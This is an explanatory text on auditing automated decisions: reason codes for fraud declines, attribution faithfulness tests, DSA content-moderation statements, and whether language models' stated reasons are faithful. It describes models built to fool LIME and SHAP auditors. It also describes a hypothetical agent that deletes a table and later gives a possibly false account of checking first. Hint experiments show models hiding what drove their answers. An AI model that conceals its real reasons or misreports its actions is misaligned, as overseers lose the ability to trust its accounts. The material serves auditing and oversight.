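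A customer's right to this explanation is less clear in a fraud case than in a credit case. A blocked account might affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but one failed payment may not. The size of the contract in the Austrian case doesn't settle the question, because that case was about what the company had to explain. A fraud-scoring supplier may also count as making the decision, because in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

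These articles may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, the proposal included a change to Article 22, but a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it in early 2026. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its position in February, after which it will negotiate with the Council. Until they agree on a text, the current GDPR applies.

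### Telling the customer without helping the fraudster

Thieves can also learn what to change from an explanation meant to help honest customers. Someone with a stolen card who learns that 500 euros was too much for a new device can try 440, which would pass under the simplified formula with a score of 0.74.

Disclosing reasons is a bigger problem for fraud checks than for credit. An applicant who learns that missed payments caused a refusal can't erase them and has to pay on time from then on, which is what the lender wants. A fraudster who learns why a payment was blocked can lower the amount within seconds and may be able to disguise the device. Some reasons also reveal an investigation. A gang that read "This device has been used with six other cards" would learn that the company had linked the cards.

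Keeping reasons secret only partly protects the system, because every approval or decline also reveals information. A thief could find a fixed limit between 0 and 500 euros to within one euro in nine attempts by halving the range each time. But repeated attempts are risky, since they raise the count of recent payments and may lead the bank to block the card. An explanation that includes the limit reveals it after one attempt.

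A company can therefore use two lists of codes, an internal one for analysts and auditors and an external one for customers. Part of an invented pair might look like this:

| Inputs | Internal code | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Device not seen on this account | D1: new device | We could not verify your device |
| Number of other cards used on the device | D2: device linked to other cards | We could not verify your device |
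| Amount; ratio to the customer's average | A1: unusually high amount | This payment was unusual for your account |
| Payments in the past hour and past day | V1: rapid payments | This payment was unusual for your account |

Keeping internal codes separate from customer messages gives analysts the detail they need and reveals little to thieves. It also lets the company improve the codes without rewriting the messages. Most honest customers mainly need to know how to get the payment through, for example by confirming it in the bank's app.

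Vague messages harm customers whose data is wrong. If the device lookup failed and treated a familiar phone as new, "unusual for your account" would not tell the customer what to correct. Vague wording can also hide a bad reason, since a company could decline payments because of the customer's neighbourhood and report only that they were unusual. Internal codes and customer messages can also stop matching when engineers add a code and someone assigns it to the nearest existing message.

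When a US lender denies credit, the reason it gives the applicant must be specific and name a factor it actually used, so it can't substitute a softer reason. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without disclosing how many years would have been enough. A bank could likewise explain a declined payment by naming the device but not the 450-euro limit.

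In the EU, a company that owes an explanation can't simply withhold it as a trade secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This suits fraud cases fairly well, since the authority or court can check the internal code without publishing it. But the process is slow for a dispute over one 500-euro payment, and most customers won't pursue it.

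Separate lists are defensible if the external code is always a less detailed version of the internal one. "We could not verify your device" is vague but true of both D1 and D2, whereas "Technical error" would be false. The bank can also disclose more after customers prove their identity, which keeps the details from most thieves but not from customers who commit fraud on their own accounts. The decision record should hold both codes and the version of the list that connects them, so an auditor can check whether the customer's message followed from the internal reason.

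## Testing whether reason codes reflect the model

An auditor can test whether a reason code is faithful by treating it as a claim about how the score depends on the inputs, then changing some inputs and checking whether the score changes as the code implies. The test has to be indirect because a model made of several hundred trees doesn't store a true reason that the auditor could look up.

### Three tests

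Shanklin and colleagues start from three established tests. Each requires the model, the recorded inputs and a rule for removing an input. For payments, removing an input usually means replacing it with the value from a reference payment.

Infidelity measures how well the contributions behind the codes predict changes in the score. If the device contributed 0.30, replacing the new device with a known one should lower the score by 0.30. The auditor tries many such replacements and computes:

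infidelity = average of (predicted fall in score − actual fall in score)²

The predicted fall is the sum of the contributions of the replaced inputs. An infidelity of zero is perfect.

Sufficiency measures whether the named factors support the result without the others. The auditor keeps the named factors and replaces everything else:

sufficiency = original score − score with only the named factors kept

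Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the score stayed high.

Comprehensiveness measures whether removing the named factors undoes the result:

comprehensiveness = original score − score with the named factors replaced

Here a high value is good.

### One reason, two verdicts

Suppose a fraud model scores a payment 0.9 if the device is new and the address is foreign, and 0.1 otherwise. The company gives "new device" as the reason for a payment's 0.9 score. The reference is a payment from a known device and a domestic address.

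| Test | Payment after the change | Its score | Fall in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Known device, foreign address | 0.1 | 0.8 | Best possible |
| Sufficiency | New device, domestic address | 0.1 | 0.8 | Worst possible |

Both verdicts are correct, because the high score depended on the new device, but the new device alone would not have produced it. If the model gave 0.9 when either feature was present, both verdicts would be reversed.

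Naming both factors gives a perfect result on both tests, but listing every model input would too. The company therefore has to fix the number of codes before it compares explanations.

Infidelity results can also conflict, depending on which changes the auditor tries. Shapley attribution splits the 0.8 effect equally, assigning 0.4 to each factor. Another explanation could assign 0.8 to each, since changing either one removes the whole effect.

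| Inputs replaced | Actual fall | Fall predicted by 0.4 and 0.4 | Fall predicted by 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Address | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If the auditor replaces one input at a time, the rival explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley explanation has 0.16. If the auditor always replaces both inputs, the rival has an infidelity of 0.64 and the Shapley explanation has 0.

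Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four inputs and an original score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each naming the two inputs with the largest claimed contributions.

| Claimed contributions | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
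|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one of the three tests, so a company that ran them all could publish whichever result favoured its reason codes. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding an input never lowers its score.

### The choices inside a test

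Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices in every test: what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They describe eight published tests in terms of these choices. One scores each change exactly as comprehensiveness does, but removes the top-ranked inputs step by step and averages the drops in score.

On their account, better measurement wouldn't settle the disagreement, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things. Sufficiency measures whether a factor was enough to cause the decline, and comprehensiveness measures whether it was necessary. The code "new device" doesn't specify which is meant, so the choice of test has to depend on the code's purpose.

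This argument covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Such tests can't distinguish two models that always give the same scores but compute them differently. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would find all eight tests inadequate. But a reason code sent to a customer probably only needs to reflect how the score responds to the inputs.

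Shanklin and colleagues study the Wells Fargo procedure for adverse action notices, which lists the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. They show that this amounts to a faithfulness test, though the bank's researchers didn't present it as one. The test would replace random groups of the applicant's factors with those of the approved reference and record, for each group, how far the risk score falls and what share of the notice's factors the group contains. The Wells Fargo procedure picks the notice for which these two numbers correlate most strongly, with groups weighted in a particular way.

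The setting justifies using a reference close to the approval boundary, for the reasons given earlier, but it doesn't settle how to rank factors that matter only together. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but it can hide the factor most worth correcting, and the law doesn't require a notice to state how much each factor contributed. Shanklin and colleagues don't replace the procedure's ranking, and they leave its scoring of each comparison and its use of correlation for later work.

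Notices chosen by this procedure always get the best possible result on its built-in test, so auditors can't count that result as evidence in the notices' favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns of a similar problem with some evaluations, which check whether the contributions add up to the difference in scores even though Shapley methods guarantee this by design.

As in the payment example, two references near the boundary can still give different reasons. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The main reason for the refusal was the delinquency when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but it was credit use when they compared the applicant with narrow passers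 who had more similar payment histories. Sudjianto also helped devise the Wells Fargo procedure.

### Testing on payments that could not exist

Like Shapley attribution, these tests can create payments with contradictory feature values. If the auditor changes "new device" to "known device" but leaves "days since first use" at zero, the score may fall because the two values conflict. An auditor measuring comprehensiveness would then wrongly attribute the fall to the device.

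*AttributionLab* (2023) measured this problem with image models for which the researchers knew the correct attributions. When the tests altered images in ways the models hadn't been trained on, their results agreed much less with the correct attributions.

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to remove the inputs and retrain the model without them. This suits research on explanation methods better than an audit, because retraining produces a different model, whose behaviour can't show why model 41 declined the payment.

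An auditor can instead replace related inputs together, as the Wells Fargo procedure does. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the balance, the credit limit and the share of the limit in use as one block. They don't check whether the blocks fit one another, so a balance could still be paired with an account age that makes it implausible. The auditor can reduce this risk by taking replacement values from real payments that resemble the disputed one, discarding impossible combinations and reporting how many were discarded.

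### Models built to deceive the explanation

A dishonest company can exploit these artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built discriminatory models that appeared harmless when an auditor asked for explanations. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley contributions, scores many altered copies of an input, as LIME does.

Each deceptive model had three parts. The first made decisions using only race or gender, and the second used only a harmless decoy feature. The third, a detector, sent inputs that looked real to the first part and inputs that looked altered to the second. The explanation methods query a model mostly with altered inputs, so most of the outputs they analyzed came from the second part.

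The researchers tested the attack on data about criminal defendants, local crime rates and German loan applicants. With one decoy, LIME's top reason moved from the true factor to the decoy in 100% of test cases on two datasets and 91% on the third. The attack also moved SHAP's top reason away from the true factor in 84% to 100% of cases. It worked less well against SHAP with two decoys, succeeding in 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where they tried it.

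The safeguards on the decision record wouldn't expose this deception. The detector is part of the deployed model, so the file's hash would be correct and every replay would match. Inspecting the model's code could reveal the detector. In these experiments, a simple table of real decisions by race or gender could also expose the deception, because nothing else affected the biased part of the model. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find with such a table.

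Later work made the threat more realistic. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor that makes a protected feature look less important by encoding it differently, such as by grouping its values. This needs no detector and could pass for ordinary data preparation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that a company can mislead auditors even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

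*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on models for credit and reoffending. In nine of ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the true factor first in at most 5% of cases. The paper's own method did so in more than 89% of cases in every experiment. It uses real, unaltered inputs and the model's actual outputs to learn how well each input value predicts the output when random sets of the other inputs are hidden.

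This method could work from stored decision records even after a provider has retired the model. But it measures which inputs predict the decision, including some the model may not use. If a model flags new devices, and most new devices appear in foreign payments, "foreign address" could rank highly even if the model doesn't use addresses. The method is better for finding factors to investigate than for proving that a reason code is true.

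Training a substitute for a missing model is riskier. Rawal and colleagues trained several models to imitate Amazon's product rankings. The models were similarly accurate, at 69% to 72%, but differed in which features SHAP ranked as most important. An auditor who explained one substitute could not tell whether the reasons applied to Amazon's system or only to the imitation.

### What attribution cannot establish

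Even when a model isn't designed to mislead, a feature's contribution may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the score. Suppose a payment's risk score depends only on its amount, rising from 0.05 at 50 euros to 0.95 at 450, then falling to 0.80 at 500. Relative to a 50-euro baseline, the amount contributes 0.75 to the score of a 500-euro payment. A customer might conclude that paying slightly less would lower the score, but a 450-euro payment would score 0.95.

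Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference in scores and which treat separate effects separately. In the worst case, when applied to sufficiently flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, these methods do no better than random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The result doesn't apply to simple linear models. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model on inputs that answer it. In the customer's case, that means scoring a 450-euro payment.

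In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a second theorem, that no method can simultaneously rank all strongly correlated inputs, reflect each model accurately and keep the same ranking when the model is retrained. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio each rank first in about half of 20 retrained models that differ only in their random seed. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but inputs that carry the same information then tie.

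A reason code can be faithful despite this instability. If model 41 relied on income and its replacement relies on the debt ratio, each model's code can be accurate. A code averaged over 25 models would describe 24 that had no part in the decision, unless the lender based the decision on the average score of all 25. For a notice about one refusal, the shared reason code described earlier is usually simpler.

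Explanation methods also give different explanations of the same model, as FICO's comparison of Reason Reporter with LIME showed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would make reports more consistent, but two methods can still give the same wrong reason.

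*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) evaluates tests of whether explanations are faithful to a model. It defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that the test rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Because it is hard to know which explanation is more faithful, the researchers compared explanations with random ones. A test can therefore do well on this measure and still be poor at choosing between two plausible reasons.

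### Models that people can read directly

Another response is to avoid the problem by using a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If the fraud model were the written rule "new device and foreign address", an auditor could see that both conditions were necessary, and could also see any detector that would be hidden in an opaque model.

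A readable model removes the need to infer its behaviour from experiments, but its reason codes still depend partly on the lender's choices. Even the scorecard's main reason depended on which applicants the lender used for comparison. Correlated inputs can also swap positions among the reasons when the lender retrains the model.

Evidence on how much accuracy interpretable models lose is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises a 2015 benchmark of 41 credit-scoring methods, which found that combining many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The better of two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, trailed the tree-based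 system XGBoost by between 0.015 and 0.19. The paper's own interpretable neural network was never more than 0.064 behind XGBoost.

For fraud, the most relevant alternative may be the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it was competitive with XGBoost on several datasets, including one of European card payments.

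A lender can also keep a complex model but restrict it so that an increase in a risk factor, such as missed payments, never lowers the estimated risk. Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested this restriction on five public credit datasets. It reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large datasets. The model still consists of many trees, so the restriction doesn't make it readable, but it does prevent the kind of reversal in the 450-euro example.

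These results weaken the assumption that a good model has to be opaque, especially for credit, but they don't show that a payment company could use a readable model without losing accuracy. At the volumes in the earlier examples, one extra error in 10,000 decisions would mean tens of thousands more errors a day. The company should measure the difference in accuracy on its own data before it accepts an opaque model and the work of testing its explanations.

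### Choosing a test and reporting the result

If the company keeps the opaque model, the purpose of the codes should determine the test.

| Purpose of the code | Test | Check for "new device" |
|---|---|---|
| Help a customer correct a mistake | Comprehensiveness | Would the payment pass from a known device? |
| Show an analyst that the stated reasons justify the decline | Sufficiency | Would an otherwise typical payment from a new device fail? |
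| Rank factors by the size of their effects | Infidelity | Does the score fall by the stated 0.30? |

Under the simplified formula used earlier, the declined payment would score 0.50 from a known device and be approved, so "new device" passes the customer's test. It fails the analyst's test because a typical 50-euro payment from a new device scores 0.35 and is also approved. To pass both tests, the code would need to appear together with "unusually high amount".

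A reason code can be accurate without helping the customer reverse the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. One model scored 0.88 for disclosing a real reason for a refusal but only 0.23 for giving valid advice on reversing it. A company that promises customers useful advice therefore has to test the advice separately.

The auditor should fix the test in advance, as with the explanation method. The record should specify the reference payments, which inputs to replace together, the number of codes per decision and what counts as a pass. For customers, a sensible requirement for passing is that the decision changes, since a payment whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.80 would still be declined.

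The auditor then draws a random sample of declines, perhaps 1,000, and replays each one unchanged. If a replay doesn't reproduce the recorded score, the auditor should count that case separately, because the replay, not the reason code, might have caused a failed test. If all 1,000 replays match and the codes pass the test in 870 cases, the auditor would report a pass rate of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 89%, and state which test was used.

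The 87% needs a comparison, which the auditor can get by running the same test on codes picked at random from the company's list. If the random codes pass in 800 cases, the test is too easy and 87% is weak evidence that the real codes reflect the model. If they pass in only 200, the real codes clearly contain information about the model.

The auditor should also report the rate for each code, because good results for a common code can hide failures in a rare one. If "rapid payments" passed the test in only 12 of 60 cases, the company would need to find out whether the attribution method, the grouping of inputs or the label was wrong. It would also have to trace the customers who received that reason.

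## Giving reasons for content moderation decisions

The customer may have no legal right to a reason for the declined payment, but the user whose video the platform removed does have one. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. A service that restricts content or an account because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to contain:

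- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means
- the law or contract term the service relied on, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress through the service's complaint system, a dispute body or a court

This information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the phrase has no benchmark or interpretive guidance, so in practice each platform sets its own level of detail. But under Article 17 the information should also reasonably allow the user to seek redress, which suggests checking whether a user who reads the statement can find something specific in it to dispute. A statement such as "You broke our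 guidelines" fails this test because the user can only deny it.

### The public copy

Article 24(5) requires online platforms, which also spread their users' material to the public, to file each statement in the European Commission's Transparency Database without undue delay.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out a filing format with 35 fields. Some take a value from a fixed list, such as "removal of content" or "fully automated". Others take free text, including up to 5,000 characters on the facts and 2,000 on why the content broke the rule. There is no field for a score, a threshold or a model version. Dates have no time of day, so the public copy of the video's statement wouldn't show that the platform removed the video eighteen seconds after upload. The field for countries accepts only those in the European Economic Area, so it can't record a worldwide removal.

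One required field holds an identifier that the platform assigns to the statement. If the platform also stores this identifier in the decision record, an auditor who has the public copy of the statement can use it to look up the score, threshold and model version.

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. By 16 November, the search page that Brandes consulted listed 4.7 billion, also over 180 days, or about 26 million a day. Many concern shopping. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent tally of the database, Google Shopping delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

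Anyone can search and download the statements, so platforms have to remove personal data before filing them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database also leaves out the moderated content and the redress options, which matter only to the user concerned. Statements stay searchable for 180 days and downloadable for 18 months, after which the Commission moves the files to its own archive. An auditor who starts after 18 months will probably need the platform's copy.

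### Twenty-five real statements

Brandes graded the database's format against the ten questions a decision record should cover, then graded 25 real statements the same way. The format can fully cover four of the questions and partly cover two, and has no field for the other four.

| Question | What the format can hold | Statements with a full answer, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | Full answer | 25 |
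| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Full answer | 25 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Full answer | 7 (1 on a stricter reading) |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Full answer | 7 (1 on a stricter reading) |
| Who asserted what? | Part of an answer | 7 (1 on a stricter reading) |
| What does the status not establish? | Part of an answer | 0 |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Nothing | 1 (0 on a stricter reading) |
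| Why did the matter need a decision? | Nothing | 0 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Nothing | 0 |
| Where can someone challenge it? | Nothing | 0 |

To choose the statements, Brandes put the database's 396 listed platforms in a random order that others can reproduce, then took the first statement listed for each platform on 2 November 2026, skipping platforms with none. Reaching 25 statements required going through 54 platforms. Database errors forced two changes to the procedure, so two of the statements date from 10 and 13 November.

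The result for the rule is the most worrying because the format has a field for this explanation. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of those 18 restated the ground or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but not what in the item had broken it. Before opening the statements, Brandes had expected most of them to give a full explanation.

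The original coding rule accepted text that named a feature of the item, such as "Photo Quality Issue". A stricter rule, which accepted only a statement of fact about that particular item, raises the count from 18 to 24. One statement passed both rules. It explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use.

Some fields contained useless information. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts behind its decision. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement.

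The sample is so small that, even if the platforms had been chosen at random, 18 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 52% to 86%. Because Brandes took one statement per platform, a small news site counted as much as a marketplace that files millions, so the result doesn't show what share of all statements are generic. A language model did the coding, a second one reviewed it, and Brandes checked every grade, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes adopted the stricter reading after the first 13 statements had been read, though before recording any grades, and so treats the original rule's results as the main ones. The gap between 7 and 1 full answers shows how much the result depends on where a coder draws the line between a specific reason and a generic one.

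### Platforms' own reports

Large platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions. Since the second half of 2025, these reports have had to follow a common template, so researchers can compare them with the database by computer. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for eight social media platforms and 630 million statements. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms, and its two columns should match.

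| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

An auditor might well find no public statement matching the removed video if it had been on one of the platforms at the bottom of the table. Some platforms also filed late. The median delay between decision and filing was 17.6 days for TikTok, 30.9 days for X and almost zero for LinkedIn.

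The figures on automation conflict too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. When Trujillo and colleagues also counted partly automated decisions, Facebook's two figures were fairly close, so its parent company, Meta, may define "fully" narrowly. That wouldn't explain the conflict at YouTube, whose report and statements gave similar numbers of actions against ads, 48 and 49 million, but differed widely on how many involved automation. X marked nearly all its statements as not automated but dated almost every decision to the day the content was created, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

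These data don't show whether the mismatches come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law, or which figure is closer to the truth. An auditor should therefore check the video's automation field against its decision record, which shows that nobody reviewed the removal.

Even perfect agreement between the report and the statements would be limited evidence, because the platform writes both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes an outside check. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators and approved researchers request data from very large platforms. With the content and its metadata, they could reconstruct what each statement should contain and compare it with what the platform filed. This is a better test, but it is still a proposal, and researchers have found Article 40 requests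 slow and the eligibility rules restrictive.

### The 2024 European election

An election is a good test of whether people can use the database to answer a question the public cares about. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed between March and October 2024, around the European Parliament election of 6 to 9 June. They found no meaningful change in how many decisions the platforms made or how quickly, and no sign that platforms had gone back after the election to deal with posts from the campaign.

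The researchers then examined eight unusual spikes in activity and found a clear link to the election in only one. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against a wave of comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The link was clear because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. TikTok's spike on 10 May came from mass account suspensions, but its statements were too generic to show whether the suspensions were related to the election.

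The platforms had described special election measures in their official risk assessments. They may have taken preventive steps that don't produce statements, or recorded their actions under labels too broad to identify them as election measures. They may also have changed very little. The database can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant for public scrutiny. The labels didn't improve much in the database's first year. The average share of statements in one catch-all category, "scope of platform service", fell from 42.7% to 41.0%.

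No comparable study of a later election seems to have appeared yet. Such a study would face a new difficulty, because the Commission's July 2025 format change merged the separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation into one.

### Matching categories to platform rules

Platforms may not be entirely to blame for vague labels. Every statement needs a main category, and the available categories may not fit the rules that platforms enforce. Ranucci and colleagues tested this fit in October 2026. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 large services, split them into passages, and had GPT-4.1 match each passage to the categories. The catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" received 21.4% of the 6,225 matches, more than any other category.

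That figure is weak evidence. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, read 75 of the passages and agreed with only about 30% of the categories the model had assigned. The model may have overused the catch-all, or the researcher may have been wrong.

The researchers' stronger argument, which doesn't depend on a model, is that the categories overlap. Content that breaks a platform's rule on scams, for example, also breaks its terms, so "scams" and "other violation" are both true descriptions, and the format doesn't specify which to choose. A cautious legal department will probably prefer the broader one. The categories also describe harms, whereas many platform rules concern other matters, such as which sellers may open an account. Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding a mandatory field for the kind of rule enforced and extra categories for each type of service.

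For an auditor, the exact clause is more useful than any category. A platform can give the clause in the format's required text field for the contractual ground and add a link in an optional field. The linked page may change, but the Commission also keeps a database of successive versions of large services' terms, where an auditor may be able to find the wording in force when the platform removed the video. Ranucci and colleagues took their documents from this database.

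### Volume, privacy and evasion

The most obvious reason platforms keep statements short is volume. If someone spent one minute writing each of the 26 million daily statements, the work would occupy about 54,000 people on eight-hour shifts, so software has to write nearly all of them. But software that removes a video under a particular clause already has the clause, the policy version and the time, and can insert them into a template with almost no extra work. Volume is a better justification for omitting facts about the content, because a model that returns only a score doesn't identify them.

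Privacy limits what a platform can publish. "Your video shows your neighbour's son being beaten" may be a proper reason to give the uploader, but it can't go into a public database. The statement sent to the user may therefore contain more than the public copy, and it must at least contain the redress options. Brandes read only public copies, so the 18 statements without an explanation don't prove that 18 users received none. Still, the Commission expects the public copy to contain the required information except personal data and redress options. A clause number is neither, so privacy doesn't explain its absence. An auditor should ask for both versions and treat any difference beyond those two exceptions as something the platform has to explain.

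As with fraud checks, some detailed reasons can help people evade detection. If a platform tells a user that a scene on a train roof broke clause 4.2, the user can remove the scene, which is what the platform wants. But if it also reveals that the model missed the same scene at low resolution, the user can upload it again in that form. Platforms can therefore name the content and the rule while keeping thresholds and detection methods in the decision record. The danger is probably greatest with organised spam, and Article 17 already exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content.

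### Two statements for the removed video

Suppose the platform's system writes a description of each video before it decides, as ByteDance's does. For the removed video, it described a person on the roof of a moving train. A generic statement might read:

> We removed your video because it violates our Community Guidelines. We use a combination of technology and human review to keep our community safe. You can appeal this decision.

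A specific one might read:

> On 14 September 2026, we removed your video in every country, with no end date. From 0:12 to 0:19, it shows a person standing on the roof of a moving train. Clause 4.2 of our rules (version 8) bans footage of dangerous acts, except in news reports. Software found and removed the video. It did not check for the news exception, and nobody reviewed the decision. We have not judged whether the video is illegal. If the video is a news report or does not show this scene, you can complain using our form until 14 March 2027. You can also go to a dispute body or a court.

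| Part of the statement | What an auditor can check in the generic version | What an auditor can check in the specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nothing | Whether the file shows this scene at 0:12 |
| Rule | Only that the guidelines exist | Whether clause 4.2 was in force that day and covers the scene |
| Automation | Only how the company works in general | Whether the decision record lists a human review |
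| Restriction | Whether the video is gone | Whether it is gone in every country, and since when |
| Limits | Nothing | Whether another system later treated the video as illegal |
| Challenge | Whether some form of appeal exists | Whether the form works and reviewers consider the news exception |

The most misleading sentence in the generic version is the one about human review, because it can be true of the company even if nobody looked at this video. The specific version makes the platform's mistakes much easier to catch, which may be another reason companies avoid such detail. The specific version contains no personal data, so the platform could file all of it publicly except the last two sentences, which cover redress.

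The video may contain the scene but have been removed for another reason. To test this, the auditor can cut those seven seconds and run model 17 again. A score just below 0.80 would prove little, because the unedited video might score that low on a second run. The auditor should also cut other seven-second stretches. If the score falls to 0.30 without the train scene but stays near 0.80 after every other cut, the statement gives the real reason. If every cut lowers the score by about the same amount, the platform has described the video accurately but hasn't shown why the model flagged it.

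## Using a language model's own stated reasons as evidence

A language model can give reasons for a decision in plain words, which a fraud model made of decision trees can't do. The agent that deleted "orders_old" may have written its reasons before it sent the command, and the user can ask for them afterwards. Stated reasons are easy to read and often persuasive, but they may not be what caused the decision.

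### Before, with and after the decision

Suppose we have three texts about the deletion. Before sending the command, the agent wrote, "The name ends in _old, so this is a leftover copy." The automatic check returned "allow" with the rationale "The user asked for a clean-up." The next day, the user asked the agent why it had deleted the table, and it answered, "I confirmed that nothing was using it."

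A language model continues from what it has already written, so the sentence about the name could have influenced the command that followed. But the agent might have deleted the table regardless of what it wrote first.

If the check generated "allow" before its rationale, the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. Software often sorts the two into named fields and loses their order, so the record should keep the raw output.

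The answer given the next day can't have influenced the deletion. The model produced it from the text of the conversation and the user's question, and a leading question could have produced a different answer. If the provider had replaced the model overnight, a different model would have written the explanation. The answer is still useful because it can be checked. If the agent did confirm that nothing was using the table, the log should contain the query it ran to find out.

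| Text | What it could show about the cause | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the decision | Which facts and plans the model had put into words by then | That the decision depended on them, or on nothing else |
| Rationale returned with the decision | The grounds given at the time, and a possible influence if they precede the verdict | That the verdict rested on those grounds |
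| Account given later | Where to look for evidence | What happened in the original run |

### The hint experiments

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

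In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned hints in the prompt that influenced their answers. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. Such hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, and the explanations almost never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

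In one example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly answered 1 to a number puzzle, but changed their answer to 0 when a hint suggested it. Most then gave the reader a plausible argument for 0 without mentioning the hint.

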